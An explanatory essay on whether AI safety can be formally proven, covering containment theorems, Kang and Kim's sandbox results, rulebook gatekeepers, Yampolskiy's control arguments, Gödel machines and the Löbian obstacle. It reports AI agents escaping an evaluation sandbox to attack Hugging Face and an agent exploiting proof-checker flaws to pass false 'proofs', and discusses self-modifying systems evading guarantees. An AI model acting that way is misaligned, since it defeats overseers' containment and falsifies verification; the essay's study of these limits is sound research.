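# Whether safety is unprovable for any superintelligence or only for trained neural networks

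## What a proof of safety would have to say

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. One proposed way to keep such a system from doing great harm is formal verification, which means proving mathematically what a program will and will not do. Engineers have verified compilers and at least one operating-system kernel this way, but researchers disagree about whether anyone could do the same for a superintelligence.

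Some think nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, however it was built. Others think the obstacle is the way developers build AI today. An automatic training process sets the billions of numbers that produce a current system's behaviour, so there is no written design to base a proof on. On that view, it might be possible to prove a system safe if it were built differently.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that safety is unprovable for any superintelligence and that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, never wholly safe AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no general test for safety exists and conclude that developers should build AI from parts they have already proved safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the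 only guaranteed path to controllable AI and expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks. Andrew Dickson doubts this programme, arguing that proofs are about symbols and that nobody can describe the physical world exactly enough for a strong guarantee to apply to it.

The answer matters for law as well as engineering. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the US and the UK that would ban such systems, and a ban needs a rule for when it ends. In *Roman Yampolskiy*, a June 2026 episode of The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, Yampolskiy asked for a pause in frontier development until someone solves control, and added that if control is unsolvable the pause "becomes a permanent ban". Legislators could make proof of safety the condition for ending a ban. If no superintelligence can be proven safe, the ban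 would never end. If only trained neural networks can't be proven safe, developers could meet the condition by building another kind of system, and the debate would shift to how much capability they would lose by doing so.

Actual proposals to ban superintelligence don't make proof the condition for lifting the ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Scientists reach consensus on the safety of aircraft and vaccines without proofs, so showing that safety is unprovable would not by itself make that prohibition permanent. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar propose an outright ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and their summary gives no condition for lifting it. But their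 separate pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal regulator has its rules in place.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A program is a finite list of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. A specification states exactly what the program must or must not do, such as "Never open a connection to an address outside this list." "Harm nobody" is too vague to be a specification, since two reasonable people can watch the same run and disagree about whether the program broke the rule. Many specifications also need a world model, a formal description of the system's surroundings from which one can work out what an output would cause. For example, whether the output "open valve 3" floods a cellar depends on the pipes, so a proof that no cellar floods needs a mathematical description of them.

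A proof of safety is then a finite argument, which a machine can check, that a given system meets its specification on every input, relative to stated assumptions. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, write the claim in symbols:

$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$$

A proof that program P is safe would have to show that, for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation. One run with a violation disproves this, but even a million runs without one show only that those runs were safe. Kang and Kim give the example of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out by chaining together vulnerabilities that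 no test had covered.

A proof of safety is a finite argument that must cover endlessly many runs. Take a program that stores one number, x, which starts at 0. At each step the program reads an input of zero or more and sets x to x + input or 10, whichever is smaller. The specification requires that x never fall below 0 or rise above 10. Inputs of 4, 3 and 9 take x to 4, then 7, then 10, so that run meets the specification. But even if the inputs are only whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 10²⁰ different runs of twenty steps. Testing them all at a billion runs a second would take more than three thousand years and would still leave step twenty-one untested.

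A short proof uses an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. It holds at the start because x is 0. Suppose it holds before some step. Neither x nor the input is negative, so x + input is at least 0. The step sets x to the smaller of that sum and 10, so the new x is between 0 and 10 and the invariant still holds. By induction, we can conclude without tracing any run that it holds after every step of every run.

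Suppose a saboteur adds a line that skips the cap when the input is exactly 48,611. Tests will almost certainly miss it. The proof fails at that line, because x + 48,611 is more than 10.

But the proof depends on its assumptions. If negative inputs are allowed, a first input of −5 takes x to −5. The hardware can cause a less obvious failure. Many computers store a whole number in 32 bits and wrap round to negative values when a sum gets too large. On such a machine, with x at 5, an input of 2,147,483,647 produces a sum of −2,147,483,644. This is smaller than 10, so x takes that value. The proof is correct for ideal whole numbers, but the machine uses 32-bit numbers that wrap round.

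A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. Kang and Kim identify four parts: the verifier (the program that checks the proof), the logic, the specification, and the match between the model and the deployed system. Even the verifier can have flaws. A 2026 release of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three that AI-driven testing had found. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to get two "proofs" of a false statement accepted.

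### Where a network's numbers come from

A neural network is also a program, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation to each sum (replacing negative values with zero, for example) and passes the results to the next layer. Programmers design the layers but do not choose the weights.

An algorithm called gradient descent sets those. Imagine a network with a single weight w, whose output is w times its input, and one training example: for input 2 the right answer is 6. Start with w = 1. The output is 2, and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w, here −16, which means that raising w lowers the error. So the algorithm moves w a little way against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the squared error drops to 5.76.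 The next step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it as close to 3 as one likes. A large network follows the same rule for every weight at once, over a vast number of examples:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here L is the error and η is the step size. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that this is much easier than searching all possible Python programs for one that performs well, since that search has no slope to follow. They credit the success of neural networks to having such a slope and treat the opacity of the resulting networks as a separate matter.

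Anybody can see why the answer is 3 when there is only one weight, but when there are billions, each small adjustment depends on the values of all the others at that moment, and its only justification is that it reduced the error. A complete training log would show how any weight reached its value without giving a reason for it. The 10 in the little program is there because the specification caps x at 10, but a weight of 0.0137 has no such explanation. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct, and that turning this argument into formal steps should greatly speed the search for a proof. An engineered system comes with such an argument because someone wrote or chose its parts for reasons a person can follow, whereas the behaviour of an opaque learned system comes from trained numbers that no one can yet explain.

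Even if no one can explain how a trained network works, a proof that it is safe may still exist, because its weights can all be read and its arithmetic is completely defined. Opacity makes such a proof hard to find, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it poses any worse obstacle.

### Four ways to be out of reach

"Unprovable" can refer to several different problems, one of which concerns whole classes of programs. A decision procedure is a single method that gives a correct yes or no for every member of a class, and a class without one is undecidable. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Rice's theorem extends this to any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Both results still allow proofs about particular programs. The min program belongs to the undecidable class of all programs,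 yet its proof took only a paragraph. Kang and Kim call it a misreading to infer from undecidability that no proof exists for a given system.

This obstacle doesn't come from training, and it affects hand-written code just as much. If anything, a bare network has an advantage over most programs because, as Melo and colleagues note, one pass through it always finishes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the same work, that this advantage can disappear once someone runs the network in a loop as an agent. They propose building in a guarantee that the loop ends.

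A statement about one program can also be true and yet have no proof in the chosen logic. For any consistent formal theory T whose axioms and rules are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can write a program that checks every possible proof in T, one after another, and wipes the disk if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Since T is consistent, the program will never wipe the disk. But T cannot prove this, because such a proof would amount to a proof in T of T's own consistency, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A stronger theory can prove the program safe, but then one has to trust the stronger theory. The example is contrived, but the program is short and transparent, so opacity is not the obstacle here either.

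Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that incompleteness affects AI much more widely. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy as one string x, and shows that for large enough n a fixed sound theory can prove no statement of the form "x complies with the policy and x has complexity above n". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, but this does not follow. For large n, such theories cannot prove that x has complexity above n, whatever the policy is, but certifying compliance does not require proving that. Suppose the policy is that a car stay below 30 km/h, the input is a gigabyte of camera noise and the output is 20. A verifier can confirm compliance by checking that 20 is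 less than 30, without proving anything about the complexity of the noise.

A more practical worry is that a proof of safety may be too long. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking them all would settle any safety question about it. Similarly, Melo and colleagues observe that one could decide whether a network with L bits of input is safe by trying all 2ᴸ inputs. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ inputs. Such a problem is intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but takes more computation than anyone could carry out. But exhaustive checking is the crudest kind of proof, and the min program shows that a good proof can be much shorter. It is not known whether large trained networks have short proofs of anything important. If they don't, training could plausibly be the cause.

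Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. On The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, Yampolskiy said that no human could verify a proof a billion pages long. That is surely right, but no human needs to read it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker for the Metamath system that is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. A billion pages is roughly three terabytes of text, which a machine can process. People would have to trust the 300 lines and everything else the check relies on.

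*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses "unverifiability", a term it credits to Yampolskiy, for both undecidability and intractability. Using one term for both is risky here because a particular system may still have a safety proof even if safety is undecidable for its class, while intractability can make a proof infeasible for the very system someone wants to run.

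Finally, we may lack an adequate formal statement of safety to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to write a formal specification that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. They treat "don't drive humanity extinct" as a harder case and leave it for later. The model of the world used in a proof can also be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's tests treated the sandbox's package registry, the service from which programs download software, as a channel for fetching packages, but attackers could also make the real registry send its own requests. Kang and Kim conclude that a proof about the sandbox as modeled in the tests would have been valid, but the agents would have escaped anyway.

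Training doesn't cause this last obstacle, although the two often occur together. Developers train networks to recognise photographs of cats because nobody has defined in symbols what such a photograph is, and a hand-built recogniser would lack that definition too. Two questions therefore apply to each case that follows, from the impossibility theorems to systems that researchers designed for checking: which of these four obstacles stops the proof, and did training introduce it?

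## The 2021 theorem that no procedure can check every program for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) models a superintelligence as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world through its output. The machine is containable, under the paper's definition, if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly decides whether the run will cause harm. The theorem is that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. In early 2021, many press reports presented it as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

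### From halting to harm

The proof starts from Turing's result that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write a program G that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G would loop forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. When G is given its own text, it therefore loops if Halt's answer is that it stops, and stops if Halt's answer is that it loops. Both answers are wrong, so Halt cannot exist.

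Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm with a two-line program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() is an explicit routine that injures people and then halts. T runs in isolation, so the first line hurts nobody, and the second line runs only if the first one halts. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a correct Harm procedure could apply it to HaltHarm with the input (T, I) to find out whether any T halts on any I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no correct Harm procedure exists.

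The argument so far concerns the class of all programs. To extend it to superintelligence, the paper assumes that, because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and D must include every input such a machine could run. R's language must also contain an operation that harms people. The paper concludes that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

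Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, with "never answers" as one possible result. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is too broad, since a procedure can decide whether a program is longer than a thousand lines or whether it stops within a hundred steps on the input 5. Harm doesn't quite fit Rice's theorem, because two programs can return the same answer while only one of them opens a valve along the way. Kang and Kim avoid the theorem for this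 reason and argue directly from the halting problem.

The proof doesn't refer to training. The authors mention machine learning only as background, when they describe a system that learned to play arcade games and remark that programs which adapt by learning are harder to predict. R could be a trained network running in a loop or a program that an engineer wrote line by line, and HaltHarm itself is transparent. If the theorem did rule out a safety proof for every superintelligence, it would rule one out for hand-written systems too, so giving up neural networks would not make safety provable.

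### From every program to one superintelligence

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Their main objection is that engineers never have to judge an arbitrary program, because they study the particular one they are building. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is easy to predict.

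The Cambridge researchers respond to the assumption about simulation by arguing that designers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary subroutines. They doubt that a system that did run them would count as superintelligent, since useful routines are likely to finish and help with the problem at hand. They accept that an AI might still be too complicated to predict in practice and consider this a serious source of risk.

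Even a system that runs arbitrary subroutines may have an easy safety proof. Consider a program that accepts any other program, runs it in isolation and prints the result on a screen. It can simulate every Turing machine. Suppose the specification is that valve 3 stays shut. This holds on every input if the isolation is sound and no instruction in the outer program operates a valve, so a proof only has to establish those two facts. The programming language can still include a command that opens valves, as the assumption requires, even though the outer program never uses it. HaltHarm is hard to judge because whether it does harm depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, but a machine can run arbitrary computations without its dangerous actions depending on their outcomes.

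A superintelligence is useful only if people act on its output, so a specification has to cover what that output causes. Writing one is difficult, but the theorem has no bearing on this difficulty because it assumes that someone has already specified perfectly what counts as harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that designers could restrict themselves to programs they can verify. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they think no restricted class would be enough for a superintelligence, which would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), carry powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They also think a machine could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change within the limits that available verification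 techniques impose.

None of those features prevents a proof. A programmer could write the min program, which keeps x between 0 and 10, in any Turing-complete language, and its proof covers infinitely many inputs. Solving hard problems doesn't require unlimited computation either. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit on a system's running time. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would take about two weeks to reach it. The limit loses only the answers that would have come later. Because a program can read only a finite amount of input in that time, the limit also makes the undecidable problem decidable, though still intractable.

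The paper's answer is more persuasive as a prediction that the programs people can prove safe will always be much weaker than those they can't. That may turn out to be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

The paper uses the busy beaver problem to illustrate how quickly analysis becomes hard. Among all Turing machines with n internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks. No algorithm can identify it for every n. When the paper appeared, nobody had settled even the five-state case, because about 40 machines seemed to run for ever and no one could prove that they did. The paper suggests that inspecting a superintelligence must be harder still.

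In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a proof that the Coq proof assistant checked. People have therefore found proofs about every machine in this small set, though the class of all Turing machines remains undecidable. The work took decades, even though the machines are tiny tables that anyone can read. CSER's researchers remark that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but nobody tried to obscure the busy-beaver candidates, which came from listing all possible tables. Trained weights also come from a search rather than from anyone's plan. This is only a resemblance, but it gives some support to the view that the trouble lies in how developers obtain their programs.

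### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose building AI from proven parts. They express the requirement as a judge function J(i, o), a program that returns true when output o of a model M is acceptable for input i. Designers would start with a finite set of models that provably meet this requirement and operations that provably preserve it, and build only what they can assemble from these. There are infinitely many such systems, and the record of how each was assembled serves as its proof.

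Much depends on whether a property proven for each part still holds when the parts are combined. Halting does, since a stack of fifty network layers finishes if each layer finishes. But combining harmless parts can often produce a harmful system. Encrypting a hospital's records is safe as long as somebody holds the key, and deleting a key that nobody needs is safe, but a system that encrypts the records and then deletes the key destroys the records. Designers would have to prove that each way of combining parts preserves the property. Melo and colleagues do this for halting but not for harm in general.

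A proposed alternative is to filter the output. The system computes the output of a program M and runs a check J on it. If J approves, the system releases the output. Otherwise it releases a default output that J accepts. It is then easy to prove that J accepts everything the system releases, and the proof requires no understanding of M, which can be an enormous trained network. A small example is an image classifier that should report its confidence that a picture shows a cat as a number from 0 to 1. Training doesn't guarantee that the raw number stays in that range, but a final function that clips it does. The filter adds running time, and the system loses accuracy whenever the default replaces a better answer.

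M must also finish, or J never has an output to check. For a network that runs in a loop as an agent, Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They would limit the system to about 32 final states so that a group of specialists could examine each one.

Safety then depends entirely on J, and the authors acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output, but for a car at speed with a child in front and a wall on either side, there may be no default that a sensible judge would approve. A judge that looks at outputs one at a time can also approve each step of a plan whose total effect is harmful, as with the hospital's records. Replacing M with hand-written code would solve none of these problems, and a good J would work just as well if M were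 an opaque trained network.

### Searching for exploits and searching for proofs

A specification that forbids one definite event, such as an escape from a sandbox, is much easier to write than a judge of human values. Kang and Kim ask what undecidability means for such specifications. Logicians call a claim Σ₁ if it asserts that some case passes a finite check, and Π₁ if it asserts that every case does. An attacker can prove the Σ₁ claim "this sandbox has an exploit" by producing one input that lets a program escape, but no single run can prove the Π₁ claim "this sandbox is safe".

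Even a very thorough AI search for exploits cannot make up for the defender's disadvantage. Suppose a trained model proposes attacks on a program, a checker tries each one, and the system declares the program safe if no attack works within the limit set for that program. Kang and Kim prove that any such system will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is and whatever computable rule sets the limit. A better model finds more exploits within the same limit, but failing to find one still doesn't prove the program safe. Monitoring a program in a sandbox doesn't help either, because the sandbox works only if every path out of it passes through the monitor, and that is again a claim about all paths. Kang and Kim argue that finite memory makes no practical difference, because a defender can test only a tiny part of a real computer's possible states.

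A defender can still look for a proof about the particular program, such as an invariant. The proof is a finite object that a machine can check, so the defender, like the attacker, is then searching for a single witness. AI may help with this search. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with versions for the Lean proof checker. Kang and Kim observe that the system that produced the manuscripts used the same loop of proposing and checking as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

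The search for a safety proof can fail even for a safe program. Kang and Kim therefore advise developers to design a system so that it has a safety proof before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards. This is easier for engineers who choose each part for a reason than for developers who train a network and then inspect it.

### What a sound checker has to refuse

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether each may run. The gatekeeper follows a finite rulebook, and each approval needs a certificate that a machine can check. A rulebook is sound if it never approves an unsafe program. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook whose checking program is n bits long fails to approve some safe program of about n bits.

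The proof constructs this program, q, using a standard technique that lets a program contain its own text. The program searches through all possible certificates for one that would get q approved, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook approved q, then q would find the certificate and perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q, so q searches forever and never does anything forbidden. The checking program and q are about the same length because most of q's text is a copy of the checker. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers, and each time it was about 940 characters longer than the checker.

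Another of his programs, which needs no such trick, goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so at present no one can certify that the program is safe. The program is a few lines long and simple enough for a schoolchild to follow, so even a transparent design can lack an available safety proof.

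A time limit makes the check possible, but the check can still be slow. If the rule covers only the first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for T steps and see what happens. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because someone can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. For programs that use m bits of memory, the worst case takes on the order of 2ᵐ steps. This proof supports Kang and Kim's point about finite memory.

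But these results limit usefulness more than safety. A gatekeeper that refuses q has lost a program that did nothing of value. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its whole job if there is a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. An existing verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, works this way, admitting the programs it can prove safe and rejecting all others, including some safe ones. A gatekeeper that may refuse when in doubt need never approve a harmful program. Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion that anyone who judges whether machines are harmful must accept some small rate of error therefore holds only for a judge who has to answer yes or no every time.

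Guaranteeing safety this way sacrifices some capability, and a crude test can sacrifice a lot because it rejects many safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every machine in some families of very small machines and applied the simplest rule, which is to reject any machine that contains the forbidden action anywhere. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More refined checks would reject fewer safe machines.

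He also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs he could classify, running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. He concludes that the obstacle rarely arises with ordinary programs but always arises with programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. A superintelligence might well write such programs, so the results from random programs are little reassurance. Refusing any program whose safety is in doubt also works against these programs, provided the checker is sound.

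### Whether more information makes a proof harder

Trained networks contain much more information than any of these small programs. A large network's weights can fill terabytes. Hasan's incompleteness result measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, so it seems a natural place to look for an obstacle that affects trained systems more than designed ones.

However, the theorem is about records of single interactions, not weights. Applied to weights, the same mathematics would show only that a fixed theory cannot prove their complexity exceeds a certain threshold, which again leaves open whether the theory can prove the network safe. If a designer adds a final step that clips a network's output to the range from 0 to 10, the same short proof that the output stays in range works for ten weights or a trillion. The Goldbach program, by contrast, contains very little information but has no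 known proof.

Hasan's own remedy also counts against the broad reading of the theorem. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output for a checker to verify. If one fixed checker can accept such proofs for outputs of any complexity, it certifies those outputs, which no fixed verifier can do according to the paper's corollary.

When a safety property depends on the weights in detail, a proof must take account of them and a checker must read them, which can make the proof long. A proof about a hand-written system containing millions of separate facts could be long for the same reason.

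Some worst-case results show that simple networks are easier to check than general programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a result by Ayushi Agarwal about checking whether a system has an alignment property on all its inputs. The problem is undecidable for architectures that can express any computation, but only NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which data passes through the layers once. NP-hard means, roughly, that every known method is impractically slow on the hardest large cases.

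Despite the paper's title, Großmann concedes that such results don't make every restricted system or alignment property hard to verify, so the argument against general guarantees depends on open-ended deployment. Großmann considers it a strong assumption that anyone could model a changing environment accurately enough, and adds that systems which are each aligned can still do harm together. These serious objections apply to both engineered and trained systems.

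### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) bases his argument for impossibility on more than the halting problem. He repeats a distinction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, drew between two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that someone has a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for the mathematical sense, but his case mixes theorems with definitions, predictions and analogies.

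He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He then describes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when it is safe. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop because it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger would benefit from exercise.

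Yampolskiy gives a short Gödel-style proof against explicit control. Suppose a machine receives the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. The proof is valid, and it shows that no agent, human or machine, can carry out every conceivable order. But safety doesn't require obedience to every order. A car whose specification is to stay below 30 km/h still meets it if the car receives the order "Disobey!" and keeps driving at 20.

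Yampolskiy makes a different kind of argument against delegated control. Suppose a machine acts on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. He thinks those improved people would have values so unlike ours that we would in effect have handed the world to someone else. This argument combines a definition of control with a prediction about how far values would drift. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that give up some safety or some control, and he graphs the trade-off without deriving it.

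Yampolskiy also cites impossibility results from other fields as evidence. Some are real theorems, but someone has to show that they apply to AI. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for example, argued that a regulator can never be perfect if it gets information about disturbances only through the error it is supposed to remove, since with no error it would get no information. A thermostat of this kind can't hold a room at exactly 20 degrees, but it can keep the room between 19 and 21, and many safety specifications are bounds of this sort. Yampolskiy would reply that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake, but a proof that a system always stays within a safe bound would not be partial in the sense he objects to.

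He quotes another argument that somebody could take an AI with a valid safety proof, remove the safeguards and release the altered copy. That is surely possible. The original proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to the copy, so a government that relied on such proofs would need some other way to stop people from running unproven systems.

Yampolskiy's comparison of safe superintelligence with a perpetual motion machine has reached a wider audience. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, including Yampolskiy's, into their premises. They classify the comparison as a definitional premise, which fits because he stipulates the likeness without deriving it. Perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, but no known law prevents a program from preserving an invariant for ever, and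 on ideal hardware the min program does so.

Another premise in Koçak and colleagues' breakdown is that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. They find that this rests on an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. This generalisation from experience is a good reason for caution, especially since people have found errors even in proof checkers. But a safety proof only has to exclude bugs that violate the specification. Yampolskiy also holds that verification can approach certainty without ever reaching it. He is right, because every proof about a physical machine depends on a trusted base, but this limit applies equally to simple verified systems such as a lift controller.

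Another premise in the breakdown is harder to answer. A machine that modifies itself could store parts of its code in its environment, so a guarantee about the original code might soon cover very little of what is running. A proof about a program applies only to that program, and a rewrite produces a different one to prove safe. Yampolskiy can draw on mathematics that deals with this problem directly, including theorems by Gumbau Mezquita. The difficulty arises whether people trained the first version or wrote it by hand.

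## Machines that rewrite themselves: the Gödel machine and its obstacles

A program that rewrites itself could stay safe if it checked each new version before running it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a design, which replaces its own code only after proving that the replacement is worth making. People would write its initial code, and no part of it has to be a neural network, so training can't be the cause of the obstacles it faces.

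### Proof before every rewrite

A Gödel machine starts by running two programs in parallel. One chooses actions in the outside world by any ordinary method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code and whatever its designers know or assume about the environment. The axioms also include a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

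The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved a statement of this form:

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

If the machine keeps its present code, it continues searching, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is the best available by its own utility function.

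A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. Schmidhuber considers whether the machine might give itself a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards. He replies that it would first have to prove the change worthwhile under its present utility function, and a switch to a bogus one could not be justified that way. The machine would delete the proof searcher in some dull environments, such as one where pressing a single lever as fast as possible earns the most reward.

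A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite increases its expected utility, so the proof covers safety only if the utility function does. A machine rewarded for moving water could prove that a rewrite moves more water, adopt it, and flood a cellar because its utility function ignores flooding. To guarantee safety, designers would have to change what the machine must prove, for example by requiring a proof that each new version keeps the valve to the cellar shut.

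### Why it has remained a theoretical design

The search for proofs is extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 16 possible instructions and the right program is 50 instructions long, it gets one part in 16⁵⁰ of the time, so the search can take about 10⁶⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal because this factor doesn't grow as the problems get harder, but no computer could perform that many steps. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but only after the slow searcher has found a proof that doing so is worthwhile. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems designers should supply at the start to make a practical machine possible.

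This obstacle may shrink because the optimality result holds for any initial searcher. Designers could use a modern AI system that is good at finding proofs and check those proofs with a small verifier.

The axioms about the environment are a harder problem to solve. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such an agent has to assume prior probabilities for different environments, and that because this choice is arbitrary, the agent's proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Suppose a new pump controller saves $10 a day but costs $500 on a day when its sensor fails. The machine can prove an expected gain of $5 a day if its axioms put the daily chance of failure at 1%, or an expected loss of $15 if they put it at 5%. Both proofs are valid, and only data about sensors can show which one applies.

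The objection is weaker when the specification concerns the program's own outputs. A proof that the new version never sends an "open" command to valve 3 needs an accurate description of the hardware, but no probabilities about the weather or the sensor.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building successors much like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that follows the same rule.

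Let T be the formal theory in which the agent reasons, and let φ be the statement "opening valve 3 floods no cellar." The agent may open the valve only if it finds a proof of φ in T. It hasn't found one, but it could hand the job to a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. Before doing so, it has to prove in T that the successor will not flood a cellar. The natural argument has three steps:

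1. The successor opens valve 3 only if T proves φ.
2. If T proves φ, then φ is true.
3. Therefore, if the successor opens valve 3, no cellar floods.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 looks harmless, but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove it only when T already proves φ. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

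The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" creates no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. This means "not φ" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

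The agent can therefore use this argument to approve the successor only if a proof of φ already exists in T, and it would have to establish this separately for every action the successor might take. That defeats the purpose of handing over to a system that can find proofs the agent has not found. Suppose instead that opening the valve would flood a cellar, and that T can prove this. If T is sound, the successor will never find a proof of φ and will leave the valve shut. But proving step 2 would amount to proving T consistent, which the agent can't do in T.

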